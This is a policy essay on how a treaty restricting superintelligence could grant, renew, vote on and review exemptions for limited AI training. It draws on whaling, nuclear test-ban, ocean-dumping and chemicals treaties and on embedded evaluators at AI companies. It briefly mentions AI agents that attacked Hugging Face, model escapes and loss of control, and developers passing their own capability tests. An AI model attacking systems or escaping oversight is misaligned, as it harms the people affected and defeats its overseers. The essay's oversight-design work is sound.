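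Much of the growth came from technology. NTIA, the federal agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, points out that more and more devices contain software, so the ban now affects repairs and security research as well as films. The rules also divide exemptions into narrow classes, with separate ones for smartphones, televisions, voice assistants and routers. Asay (2024) found that courts almost never discuss the permanent exemptions in the statute, which leaves the temporary ones as the main way to escape liability. Because simplified renewal preserves old exemptions with little effort, advocates can spend their time seeking new ones.

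This growth may have done little harm. A law written to stop piracy probably shouldn't prevent a farmer from repairing a tractor, and many of the exemptions correct a ban that is too broad. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* counted only 12 lawsuits with a meaningful connection to the ban during one three-year period. The same pressures would be more dangerous under a superintelligence treaty. As general-purpose models spread into ordinary products, more companies would have sympathetic reasons to ask for an exemption, and each exemption could permit training that the treaty would otherwise forbid.

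The two procedures may have had such different results because applicants had to prove different things. Governments that wanted methyl bromide had to show that no substitute would work, which became harder as substitutes improved. Applicants under Section 1201 mainly have to show that the ban still obstructs lawful uses, which usually remains true for as long as the ban exists. The methyl bromide committee also examined every nomination whether or not anyone objected, while the Copyright Office relies on opponents to identify doubtful renewals. Film studios and device makers have money and a reason to object, but the people at risk from an exempt AI system are seldom in as good a position to object. An AI treaty therefore shouldn't treat a lack of opposition as evidence of safety.

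### What an AI exemption file should contain

An AI developer's application should show whether the exemption is still needed and whether the system is still as limited as it was when officials approved it. The file could have six parts.

| Part | What the developer submits | What assessors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The task, the customers and the standard of performance they need | To judge the need and detect wider use |
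| Training compute and data | Metered computation for every run, including later training and any larger model it learned from; the sources of the data | To check the ceiling and look for general-purpose training |
| Capability tests | Results on the permitted task and on forbidden abilities, for the approved version and the current one | To find out whether the system has become more general |
| Smaller or narrower models | Results from existing models, specialised models and models trained with less compute | To decide how much compute the task needs |
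| Security | Everyone with access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the results of attempted break-ins | To judge whether someone could steal or alter the model |
| Incidents | Every escape, misuse, attempted theft and serious failure since the last approval, including near misses | To see how the system behaves outside tests |

Inspectors should run the tests for forbidden abilities themselves, since the developer benefits from passing them. The incident record would spare officials some of the trouble the European Commission had in getting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that left an incident out of the record would lose its exemption, even if the incident would not have justified revoking the exemption.

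The comparison with smaller models is the closest equivalent to the methyl bromide test for alternatives. Before training begins, hospitals and assessors would agree on the performance patients need, such as the share of tumours the system must find at a given rate of false alarms. The developer would then train models with a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the proposed compute, which would add about 14% to the total compute used. If the model with a tenth of the compute met the standard, the exemption would cover only that much. If all three failed, assessors could use the results to estimate how much compute the task required. They should also test a model trained only on medical material, which might meet the standard with fewer general abilities.

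Renewals could start from a lower compute limit than the last approval. As with the falling ceiling, if methods in a field become f times more efficient each year, a model that took C FLOP to train needs only C / f^T after T years. A company that wants to train a replacement for the same task should get no more than that unless it proves that it needs more. If the last approval was for 9 × 10^23 FLOP two years ago and f = 3, the starting limit is 10^23 FLOP. If the company showed that progress in its field was slower, perhaps 1.35-fold a year, the limit would be about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the company would have to provide the evidence for the slower rate, uncertainty about f would lower the exemption.

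A company may instead want a better model than the one it has. The treaty could copy a rule from the Copyright Office, which treats any request to widen an exemption as a new application, even if the request would change only a few words. A hospital supplier would then have to prove that the improvement would help patients enough to justify the extra risk.

### How the procedure could fail

Small organisations may not be able to afford repeated applications. In 2024 only one digital-lock exemption had no renewal petition. It let players with physical disabilities use alternative game controls, and it was left out of the new rules. An exemption can therefore end because its users are poorly organised, even if they still need it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends users' rights over software, wrote in *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) that it had applied to renew every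 exemption it had worked to win. A file with capability tests and comparison models would cost far more than such a petition.

An AI treaty could reduce the expense by requiring a shorter file for smaller training runs. A hospital association or a government could submit the evidence of medical need once for all developers of the same kind of tool, much as governments filed for their strawberry growers. Each developer would still need its own capability tests, which the treaty body could pay for from fees that rise with training compute. If a small developer missed the deadline, the secretariat could accept its file up to a month late, with training suspended in the meantime.

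Easier paperwork creates the opposite risk, that companies will copy their last application and change the date. The Copyright Office accepts short renewals only if the wording of the exemption stays the same. That rule would be a poor safeguard for AI, since "a model that reads scans" could describe both a small program and a much more capable successor. Developers should be allowed to file a short application only if they have not altered the model's weights, given it new tools or extended its use. Even then, they should submit new incident records, and inspectors should repeat the capability tests, because better tests may reveal abilities that earlier ones missed. Officials could also select a few short applications at random each year for full review.

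A large number of applications could overwhelm the assessors. The methyl bromide committee had to assess more than 140 nominations for 2005, and an AI treaty might have many more. Suppose 1,000 exemptions each last two years, and each review takes 20 weeks of one assessor's time. The treaty body would face 500 reviews a year, or 10,000 weeks of work, enough for about 220 full-time assessors. With half that staff, it would fall further behind every year or approve applications without reading them properly.

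The drafters could limit the number of exemptions to what the assessors can review, and admit new ones only when old ones end or the assessors hire more staff. Standard assumptions would also save time. The methyl bromide committee used standard doses, approved by the parties, to treat similar requests consistently. Assessors of AI exemptions could publish the compute normally needed for common medical tasks and concentrate on companies that ask for more. If a backlog delays a company's renewal, the company shouldn't be allowed to keep training while it waits.

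Trade secrets are harder to handle because outsiders can't challenge evidence they can't see. Developers will want to hide their training methods and data from rivals, and some test results could help criminals or weapons programmes. But a company could also claim secrecy to hide embarrassing incidents. The treaty could specify which facts must be public, including the intended use, total training compute, the kinds of tests and their overall results, and a summary of each incident. Assessors could examine the code and data at the company's premises without taking copies. If a company refused them access, they should treat any claim that depends on the withheld evidence as unproved, even if the company had a good reason for secrecy.

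An exemption holder also has little reason to find out whether it could manage with less compute. A company asked to test smaller models can train them carelessly and report that they failed. The critical-use rules addressed a similar problem by requiring research on alternatives, but a company can fund research without wanting it to succeed. An AI treaty could let universities and rival companies attempt the holder's medical task, under supervision and within the ordinary limits on training. If one of them met the agreed standard with less compute, the holder's allowance would fall to that level at the next renewal.

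The treaty could also raise the fee at each renewal and spend the proceeds on that research. In New Zealand, stripping bark from logs became competitive once fumigation cost more, which suggests that higher costs can encourage alternatives even without a review. Hospitals would pay part of a higher fee through higher prices, so the fee should depend on the compute used to train a model, not on the number of patients the model serves.

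## Voting rules for changing the permitted list

Assessors can recommend granting, renewing or refusing an exemption, but under most treaties governments make the final decision. The voting rule determines how many of them must agree and what happens if too few do.

### From a simple majority to consensus

Under a simple majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half of the votes favour it. Supermajority rules require a larger share, usually two-thirds or three-quarters. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes. Consensus requires only that no member formally objects, so a doubtful government can stay silent and let the proposal pass. Under some treaties, a proposal passes automatically on a set date unless a member objects before then.

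Suppose a council of 20 governments votes on a new exemption. Each government is 60% likely to support it and decides independently of the others. If the rule requires m votes, the exemption passes with probability

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(20 − k), summed from k = m to k = 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k supporters from 20 members. The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence and is explained below.

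| Rule | Votes needed | Chance of passing if members decide independently | Chance if they vote in four blocs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Two-thirds | 14 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Four-fifths | 16 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 0.00004 | 0.13 |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to three-quarters requires only four more votes, but it cuts a proposal's chance of passing from about three in four to one in eight.

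Approval unless someone objects is less strict than unanimity, even though one government can stop the proposal under either rule, because governments often dislike a measure without wanting to block it in public. Suppose only a tenth of the governments that don't support the exemption would object openly. Each of the 20 members then has a 4% chance of objecting, and the exemption passes with probability 0.96^20, or 0.44. That is about 12,000 times the probability under unanimity, even though the governments hold the same opinions as in the table. Consensus at a meeting has much the same weakness, although a meeting makes the proposal harder to overlook.

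Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), a technical change, such as a new location for a monitoring station, passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. An amendment needs yes votes from a majority of all parties and no vote against. An AI treaty that gave each government a veto over new exemptions should copy the amendment rule, so that an exemption could not pass just because no government objected.

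Applicants may also try again after losing. If a company proposes the same exemption every year for ten years, and each vote is independent, its chance of winning at least once under the three-quarters rule is 1 − (1 − 0.126)^10, or 0.74. This overstates the problem, because governments don't change their minds at random each year, but the treaty could still require new evidence before a rejected exemption is reconsidered.

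### Blocs and trades

Allied governments often vote together. The last column of the table assumes that the 20 members form four blocs of five, each 60% likely to support the exemption. Unanimity then requires the agreement of four blocs instead of 20 separate members, and its probability rises from 0.00004 to 0.13. The simple majority, two-thirds and three-quarters rules become equivalent because each requires three blocs. Drafters who choose a threshold by counting seats may therefore get much less protection than they expect.

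Governments can also trade votes. Suppose that, of 20 members, eight want an exemption for driving models, eight others want one for drug design, and four oppose both. Neither group has a simple majority on its own. If each votes for the other's exemption, both pass with 16 votes, which meets the three-quarters and four-fifths thresholds. Holding separate votes on different days makes such a bargain harder to keep, because one group has to vote first and trust the other to follow.

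Vote trading is easiest in a council of two, such as the one in the MIRI draft. If the United States wants an exemption for its carmakers and China wants one for factory robots, each can approve the other's. A unanimity rule doesn't prevent this, because no other government has a vote, even though other countries bear part of the risk from both exemptions.

### Whaling: three-quarters in both directions

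The International Whaling Commission keeps its binding rules in a document called the Schedule, and changing it takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium that set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995) gives the vote as 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. Supporters had 78% of the votes cast but were only 68% of the governments taking part, so the moratorium would have failed if abstentions had counted toward the total. A treaty could require three-quarters of all members to approve any new AI exemption, so that abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

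New members can also change the result of a vote. The 25 countries that voted for the 1982 whaling moratorium included Antigua, Belize, Oman and the Seychelles, which had joined recently and had no whaling industry. If a council of 20 requires a three-quarters majority, a proposal with 14 votes for and 6 against fails, but it would pass 18 to 6 if four new members joined and supported it. A treaty can prevent this by fixing the size of its council.

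The whaling moratorium required a review by 1990 but no new vote to keep it in force, so its opponents have needed three-quarters of the votes to end it. They have sometimes come close to a simple majority or won one. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that in 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary". Ending the moratorium would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

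In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have let a simple majority change the Schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018) records that the proposal lost by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions. If it had passed, a one-vote majority like that of 2006 could later have reopened commercial whaling. A treaty should make its voting rule at least as hard to change as its permitted list, or supporters of an exemption will try to change the rule first.

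The same threshold also blocks tighter rules. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic won a clear majority at the 2018 meeting but fell short of three-quarters, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Permissions with broad support can still pass. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that, at the same meeting, the commission adopted an amendment on whaling by aboriginal communities, which also needed three-quarters.

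Much of the moratorium's protection comes from the fact that it stays in force by default. In 2018, a declaration reaffirming it passed by 40 votes to 27, or 60% of the votes cast. If the moratorium had had an expiry date and needed three-quarters of the votes to continue, that support would not have been enough to renew it.

### Consensus and autonomous weapons

When an activity is legal by default, requiring consensus can make it hard to restrict. One example is the talks on autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without human control. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more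 talks* (2026) reported that the effort fell short. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

With so many parties, consensus is hard to reach even when opposition is rare. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of letting a proposal through, the proposal would pass only 28% of the time. Proposals that do pass tend to be weak enough for every government to tolerate.

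In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, blames the consensus principle and urges governments to take the issue to another forum. A majority could probably write a stronger treaty elsewhere but couldn't make Russia or the United States join, so the consensus rule is only part of the obstacle. A superintelligence treaty would face the same difficulty after signature if it required consensus to lower a compute ceiling or end an exemption.

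### Hard to add, easy to suspend

Drafters can avoid this deadlock with an asymmetric rule that requires broad agreement to add an exemption but lets a smaller group suspend one.

Suppose the same council of 20 faces mixed evidence that an exempt model has learned to do AI research, and each member is 40% likely to vote for suspension. Under a symmetric three-quarters rule, suspension takes 15 votes and has a probability of 0.002. The probability rises to 0.13 with a simple majority, and to 0.75 with a threshold of seven votes, just over a third.

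The test-ban treaty uses different voting thresholds for starting and stopping the same activity. Its Executive Council must give at least 30 yes votes to begin an on-site inspection. After the inspectors' first progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop it. If the inspectors themselves recommend ending it, it ends unless two-thirds vote to continue. An AI treaty could apply the same idea to exemptions.

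| Decision | Votes needed out of 20 | If too few agree |
|---|---|---|
| Add or widen an exemption | 15 | The activity stays banned |
| Renew an exemption for a retrained or larger model | 15 | The exemption ends |
| Renew an exemption for an unchanged model | 11 | The exemption ends |
| Suspend an exemption | 7 | The exemption continues |
| Lift a suspension | 11 | The suspension continues |

A low threshold for suspension invites abuse. Seven governments could halt a rival's medical research to protect their own companies, or threaten to do so in an unrelated trade dispute. Letting a simple majority lift the suspension would limit the damage, as would requiring the seven to state their evidence. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council may respond to a frivolous or abusive inspection request by charging the government for the preparations, suspending its right to request inspections, or barring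 it from serving on the Council for a time. Similar penalties would suit abusive suspensions, as long as they did not apply to governments that had raised a reasonable alarm and turned out to be wrong.

In a council of two, the equivalent rule would require both governments to approve an exemption and let either suspend it. This would remove the veto that can keep a dangerous exemption in force under the MIRI draft. But each government might tolerate the other's exemptions in exchange for keeping its own. The treaty's technical body should therefore be able to suspend an exemption without either government's vote if tests reveal a forbidden ability.

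Renewals need a threshold too. Requiring three-quarters makes deadlock more likely to end an expiring exemption, but it can also end exemptions that most governments want to keep. Suppose each member is 80% likely to support renewing the exemption for a harmless diagnostic model. The probability of winning one three-quarters vote is 0.80, and the probability of winning five in a row is 0.80^5, or about 0.34. If governments' views barely changed between votes, the probability of winning all five would be nearer 0.80, but a company would still struggle to plan around the exemption.

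With a simple majority, the chance of five successful renewals is about 0.99, so the table uses this lower threshold for a model that has not changed. If the developer has retrained the model, the old vote is weak evidence about the new system, and the higher threshold makes more sense. Inspectors would have to decide whether a model has changed, since every developer would prefer to call its model unchanged.

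### The London Protocol's permitted list

The London Protocol bans dumping waste at sea except for materials on a permitted list, which its parties call the reverse list. The reverse list is one of the closest existing models for a permitted list in an AI treaty. National authorities must still assess each case and issue a permit before a listed material can be dumped. A two-thirds majority of the parties voting can add materials to the list or remove them.

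The Protocol took effect in March 2006. Before the year ended, the parties had added carbon dioxide captured from industrial processes to the permitted list, so that companies could store it under the seabed. Many environmentalists shared the aim of keeping the gas from warming the atmosphere, so the addition shows how an exemption can grow for respectable reasons.

Removing an entry took much longer. The parties deleted sewage sludge in October 2022, on a proposal from South Korea and Mexico. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that serves as the Protocol's secretariat, reported in *Dumping of sewage sludge at sea to be prohibited worldwide* (2022) that dumping sludge at sea had by then declined considerably, that many regional agreements and national laws already banned it, and that alternatives existed. The removal met little resistance partly because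 few countries still needed the exemption. An AI treaty can't count on demand for exempt models falling in the same way.

IMO's *Resolution LP.6(17)* (2022) forbids new permits once the amendment takes effect but lets existing ones run until they expire, or until 31 May 2027 at the latest. It also bars moving sludge to "alternative ocean placement activities", so dumping can't continue under another name. For AI, more than four years would be far too long to let training continue.

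Two changes are too few to show that a two-thirds rule favours additions, but they suggest that the threshold can be easy to meet for adding an entry that an industry wants and hard to meet for removing one that an industry still depends on.

### A door left open for peaceful explosions

A very high voting threshold can sometimes win a government's support without giving it a usable exemption. During the test-ban negotiations, China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes almost unanimous opposition to the proposal, partly because India had called its 1974 test peaceful.

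In February 1996 Iran proposed a compromise under which four-fifths of the parties could approve a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances. Several opponents showed interest because they thought nobody would ever win such a vote. Campaigners persuaded them that the clause would be dangerous anyway, because weapons laboratories could justify designing new devices by saying they hoped to meet the treaty's conditions. In a United Nations record of the negotiations, Canada warned that mentioning such explosions at all might encourage further research.

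The same objection applies to AI. If a treaty says that governments may one day permit very large "scientific" models, companies have a reason to develop the methods now and apply for permission later. A high voting threshold would stop the exemption but not the preparatory research, so the research restrictions would have to cover that work separately.

China then proposed letting a conference of the parties permit peaceful explosions by consensus. In June it said it could accept a temporary ban if review conferences would reconsider it. Canada disliked the idea but worked with China on a version other governments could accept. Under Article VIII, a party may ask a review conference to consider peaceful explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it begins work on an amendment that must rule out any military benefit. The amendment then goes to a separate conference, where one negative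 vote defeats it.

| Proposal in 1996 | Who would decide | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's draft | Conference of the parties | Four-fifths |
| China's proposed article | Conference of the parties | Consensus |
| Final treaty | Review conference, then an amendment conference | Consensus, then a majority with no vote against |

Until all of this happens, the treaty bans peaceful explosions completely. According to an official American analysis reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII*, the United States knows of no way to rule out military benefits. On that view, no amendment could meet the clause's condition.

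China signed the treaty, so the compromise achieved its immediate purpose, but nobody has tested the clause. The treaty was still not in force in April 2026 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*), and the first review conference would normally come ten years after it takes effect. China was also giving up a technology that the United States and the Soviet Union had already abandoned. A government with a large AI industry would probably want more than permission to raise the subject in ten years. The method may work better for uses that are still speculative, where a government mainly wants to avoid renouncing them forever.

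### Ways around a vote

A strict voting rule is of little use if governments can widen an exemption without a vote or escape a restriction after losing one. Under the whaling convention, a government that formally objects to a change in the Schedule isn't bound by it unless it withdraws the objection. Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts commercially. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation stating that it would not accept the moratorium. Argentina objected to the reservation and Mexico refused to regard Iceland as a party, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, but Iceland still resumed commercial whaling.

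Governments have also hunted whales under scientific permits. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986 through these routes and, in Japan's case, as a non-member of the commission. Countries reported killing 1,213 whales in 2023. Statista counts 550 of these as caught under an objection or reservation or in breach of the rules, and 294 as caught by non-members. The three-quarters rule kept the moratorium in place but didn't bind the governments that most wanted to hunt.

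The right to object may have kept some whaling countries in the International Whaling Commission after it voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling. But in an AI treaty, a government that could opt out of a restriction would have an exemption that nobody had approved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids reservations to its articles, and an AI treaty should forbid reservations to its permitted list. It should also deny parties the right to object to later decisions to remove an item from the list or lower a ceiling.

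Reinterpretation is harder to prevent because every treaty needs someone to settle what its words mean. The London Protocol's parties have used it both to tighten rules and to loosen them. In 2008 they adopted a resolution by consensus that the rules on dumping covered ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon) and that only legitimate research should go ahead. They adopted a binding amendment in 2013, but it had still not taken effect in 2022, so they were still relying on the resolution. In 2019 the parties used a similar shortcut to loosen a rule. Too few governments had ratified an amendment allowing exports of carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed, so the parties agreed that willing governments could apply it provisionally.

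An AI treaty could let members quickly adopt interpretations that narrow an exemption, but require 15 of the 20 votes for any that widen it. Governments would then argue over whether a given interpretation widens the exemption. The drafters could settle this by treating an interpretation as widening if seven members say it is. A company that wanted its general chatbot to count as a medical tool would need the same support as one asking for a new exemption.

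Finally, a government can leave. After its defeat in 2018, Japan called the commission "intolerant" and suggested that it would reconsider its membership, according to Courthouse News. It left in 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and ended its hunt in the Antarctic. The three-quarters rule was not the only cause, since Japan's proposal won only 40% of the votes cast and would have failed under a simple majority too. But a government that expects to lose every vote has little reason to stay, whatever the threshold. A departure from a superintelligence ban could be more damaging than Japan's, which did limited harm to whales, because a single country building superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose.

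Outside pressure can discourage countries from leaving or opting out. In 1974 the United States formally cited Japan and the Soviet Union under a law that allowed it to ban their fish products, because both had objected to a whaling quota and exceeded it. Both agreed to observe the next season's quotas. Scher and colleagues propose denying non-parties access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. That would be a serious penalty for most countries, but a weaker one for the United States or China, which could keep the chips already on their territory and try to make more.

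An AI treaty can at least avoid giving a departing government a head start. The test-ban treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. If an AI treaty did the same, exempt training in that country should stop on the day its government gave notice. Otherwise its companies could spend those six months training the most powerful models their exemptions allowed, then develop them further once the treaty no longer applied.

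## Independent scientific review bodies

Governments that vote on an exemption usually rely on others to tell them what the exempt system can do. If they rely on the company that holds the exemption, a strict voting rule gives little protection, because the company can mislead 15 governments as easily as one. An independent review body gives them a second source of evidence. Some treaties and laws also let such a body act on its own when it finds a serious enough problem.

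The table ranks the powers a review body can hold, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body can do | If the decision-maker disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Release its findings | It can ignore them | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Advise | Recommend a decision in a particular case | It can decide otherwise without saying why | The whaling commission's Scientific Committee |
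| Force a reasoned reply | Require a written answer by a deadline | It has to give reasons, which others can attack | The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose recommendations the Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days |
| Suspend | Stop an activity for a time | It has to overrule the body openly | The technical body in the MIRI draft, which can pause a training run |
| Veto | Refuse permission | It can't grant permission itself | American ethics boards for research on people, whose refusals a university can't overturn |

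If governments do nothing, a dangerous exemption stays in force under the first three powers, while under the last two the activity stops or never starts. A body with a strong power still needs the weaker ones, because a body that could suspend an exemption but not publish its reasons would be easy to pressure in private.

### Japan's scientific whaling permits

Scientists have only an advisory role under the whaling convention. Article VIII lets any government issue permits for its citizens to kill as many whales as it thinks fit "for purposes of scientific research". Whales killed under a valid permit are exempt from the convention's other rules, including the 1982 moratorium. A government must submit proposed permits to the commission in time for the Scientific Committee to comment, but the committee can't refuse them.

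The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) describes how Japan used this exemption. Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began an Antarctic research programme, JARPA, the following season. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee finished its final review of JARPA, Japan replaced it with JARPA II. The new programme had no end date, and its yearly targets were about 850 minke whales, roughly double JARPA's target, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The convention also allows the sale of meat from research whaling, so sales could help fund the hunt.

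Australia sued Japan in May 2010, arguing that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, was not for purposes of scientific research. The International Court of Justice asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated aims. It declined to define scientific research or to judge whether Japan's questions were worth asking, and it held that a government's own view of its purpose could not settle the matter.

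The judges accepted that researchers could obtain some of the data only by killing whales, but objected mainly to the number Japan set out to kill. Japan had not studied whether other methods could replace part of the catch. The aims of JARPA II overlapped heavily with those of JARPA, which made the larger targets hard to explain. The actual minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, and the hunters took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan never revised its targets or aims, yet maintained that the smaller catch could still give meaningful results, which suggested that the targets had been too high. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's aims.

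On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exemption. It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II. It also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for scientific review. Japan had run a programme outside the exemption for more than eight years while doing everything the committee could require.

Japan said it would abide by the ruling, which did not rule out future research permits, according to Oxford University Press's blog. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes over marine life from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which made a second lawsuit like Australia's much harder to bring. That December it began another programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, although an expert panel convened by the commission had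 found that the proposal did not show a need to kill them. The hunt continued until Japan left the commission in 2019.

*ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling*, a legal analysis of the case, credits the Court with stronger scientific fact-finding than in some earlier disputes. But the Court intervened late. The case took nearly four years and required a government willing to sue and a defendant that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If the Scientific Committee had been able to suspend permits, Japan would have had to defend its catch targets before the hunt.

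The Court's test would suit AI exemptions well because reviewers can compare the compute a company asks for with its stated aim without deciding whether the aim is good science. A company would fail the test if it kept asking for ten times the compute it used, published little about the disease it claimed to study, and never tried a smaller model.

### Chemicals: following the advice, adding exemptions

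The Stockholm Convention gives its scientists a larger part in the decision. Governments designate the 31 members of its review committee. When a government proposes banning a chemical, the committee first checks whether it persists in the environment, accumulates in living things, travels long distances and does harm. The committee then writes a risk profile, examines substitutes and the cost of controls, and recommends whether to list the chemical and with what exemptions. The Conference of the Parties makes the final decision.

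The parties have followed the committee very closely on whether to restrict a chemical. By May 2025 they had added 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals to the original twelve, each after the committee recommended it. They have been freer with exemptions. The committee's 2015 recommendation on the flame retardant decaBDE mentioned exemptions only for certain critical spare parts for cars and aircraft. When the parties listed decaBDE in 2017, they also allowed it in some textiles, in plastic parts of household appliances and in foam for insulating buildings.

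This difference probably arises because a government that disputes a chemical's toxicity has to argue with published studies, while one that says its factories need more time is itself the main source of evidence. A government would also be the main source of evidence on whether its hospitals needed a larger model. A superintelligence treaty could let the parties narrow or reject an exemption that the review body recommends, but require them to send it back for a new assessment before widening it. That would delay the change by a few months and leave a public record of what the scientists thought of it.

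### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The existing international scientific panel on AI has no say over exemptions. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel assesses existing research and produces an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It may not prescribe policy or cover military AI, and the resolution gives it no right to inspect models or demand documents.

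The UN chose the members of its scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has two American and two Chinese members, the most the resolution allows from any one country.

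The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, with the first full report due in 2027. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must make decisions about AI before they have good evidence, because it may be too late to act by the time the evidence arrives. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and calls the institutions that could do so independently "embryonic".

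In September the panel issued a brief on the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face that summer. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its conclusion that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. The brief took about two months and is the closest the panel has come to reviewing a single case. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that this slow schedule allows drafts to be checked extensively, and that the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. For exemptions that last about two years, a fast and slightly rough assessment is still much more useful than a thorough one that arrives after the exemption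 has ended.

Neutral wording has risks too. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. Such an omission would matter more in an exemption review than in a general survey of the science, because assessors have to judge a company's security and honesty as well as its model.

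The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a separate group of more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to advise the experts, who had full discretion over the content. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. This overlap makes the two bodies less likely to contradict each other, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence.

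### Assessors inside the companies

Neither group can look inside a company, but a few private assessors now can, at the companies' invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

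In its first large study with this kind of access, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A treaty body would need estimates like this to decide how fast a compute ceiling should fall, and it could hardly make them without inside access.

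The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. The two statements are consistent, but officials deciding whether a company had crossed a twofold limit would want to see the private one.

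Readers of METR's study can't check most of it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto the reports, but Anthropic can remove non-public information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

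In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication. In an exemption review, a delay could do more damage than a redaction, because a report that arrives after the renewal vote can't affect the outcome.

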